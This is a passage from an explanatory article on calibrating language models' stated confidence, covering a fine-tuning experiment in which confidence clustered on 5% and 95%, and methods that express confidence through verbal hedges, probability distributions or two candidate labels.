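The original plan kept only questions whose most common answer was right, so that the model would not learn wrong answers. This left 1,107 questions, most of them with a target of 95%. With so few examples of low confidence, the model learned to state high confidence everywhere. AUROC fell to 0.509 and accuracy dropped from 57.2% to 49.6%. These results met the plan's criteria for stopping.

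Cacioli then removed the filter and trained the model on all 2,000 questions. AUROC rose to 0.774 on questions the model had not seen in training. As a control, Cacioli trained another copy with the same targets assigned to questions at random, and its AUROC was 0.501. Learning the reply format was therefore not enough to improve AUROC.

This second result is weaker evidence because Cacioli chose the change after seeing the first version fail. A researcher who keeps adjusting a method until it passes a test will sometimes succeed by luck, and the new version was tested on the same questions as the old one. Luck is unlikely to explain such a large rise, especially since the failure had a clear cause and the change addressed it. But the result comes from one small model and one training run. Accuracy on the trivia questions also stayed about 7.5 points below its original level, so the training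 had changed the answers as well as the confidence.

The rescued model still clustered its confidence on a few numbers as strongly as before. Of 1,000 answers, it gave 494 a confidence of 5% and 498 a confidence of 95%. The answers given 5% were right 22.3% of the time and those given 95% were right 77.1% of the time, so both numbers were too extreme by 17 to 18 points. They were also the two most common targets in training, making up about 85% of the examples. Two thousand fine-tuning examples were thus enough to make a model prefer a new number, 5, without any stock phrase.

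### Words and distributions in place of one number

Asking a model to express its confidence in words avoids number tokens altogether, but it hasn't reliably helped. *Calibrating the Confidence of Large Language Models by Eliciting Fidelity* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compared words with numbers on four sets of multiple-choice questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo had a higher calibration error with words on all four, while GPT-4 Turbo had a lower error with words on two and a higher one on the other two. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, a model trained to output "low", "medium" or "high" reached an AUROC of 0.796 on mathematics, compared with 0.863 for one trained to use numbers in steps of 0.01.

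Converting each phrase to a single number also creates heaping of its own. Wang, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty*, instead represent a phrase as a distribution over probabilities. For "maybe", they suggest the density

$$f(x) = 6x(1-x), \qquad 0 \le x \le 1$$

which peaks at 50% and falls to zero at both ends. When one computes the calibration error, about 30% of each "maybe" then counts towards the range from 40% to 60%, and the rest towards lower and higher ranges. To correct an overconfident speaker, whether a radiologist or a language model, the method changes how often each phrase occurs. It might replace 30% of the uses of "likely" with "maybe".

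*Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* applied this idea to hedges in seven languages. With ordinary bins, the curves of accuracy against confidence were jagged for German, Hindi and Chinese, largely because few answers fell in the lower bins. Treating the hedges as distributions made the curves much smoother. This improves the measurement but doesn't change the models' preference for certain phrases.

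A model can also state a distribution itself. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) tests prompts that ask a model to judge how likely something is in a scenario by giving several candidate probabilities, each with a weight. If a model gave 80% and 90% weights of 0.4 each and 95% a weight of 0.2, the weighted average would be 87%, though all three candidates are round. However, the weights may also cluster on round numbers, and Jhang's study found that asking for several estimates does not always reduce bias.

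In a simpler method, Merdjanovska and colleagues asked Qwen3-32B for its two most likely labels, with a probability for each, and used only the higher probability. Calibration error fell from 0.235 to 0.202, and AUROC rose from 0.661 to 0.689. For this model, asking for a second label improved both measures more than removing the heaping by averaging over digits did, even though 93% of the numbers still fell on five values.
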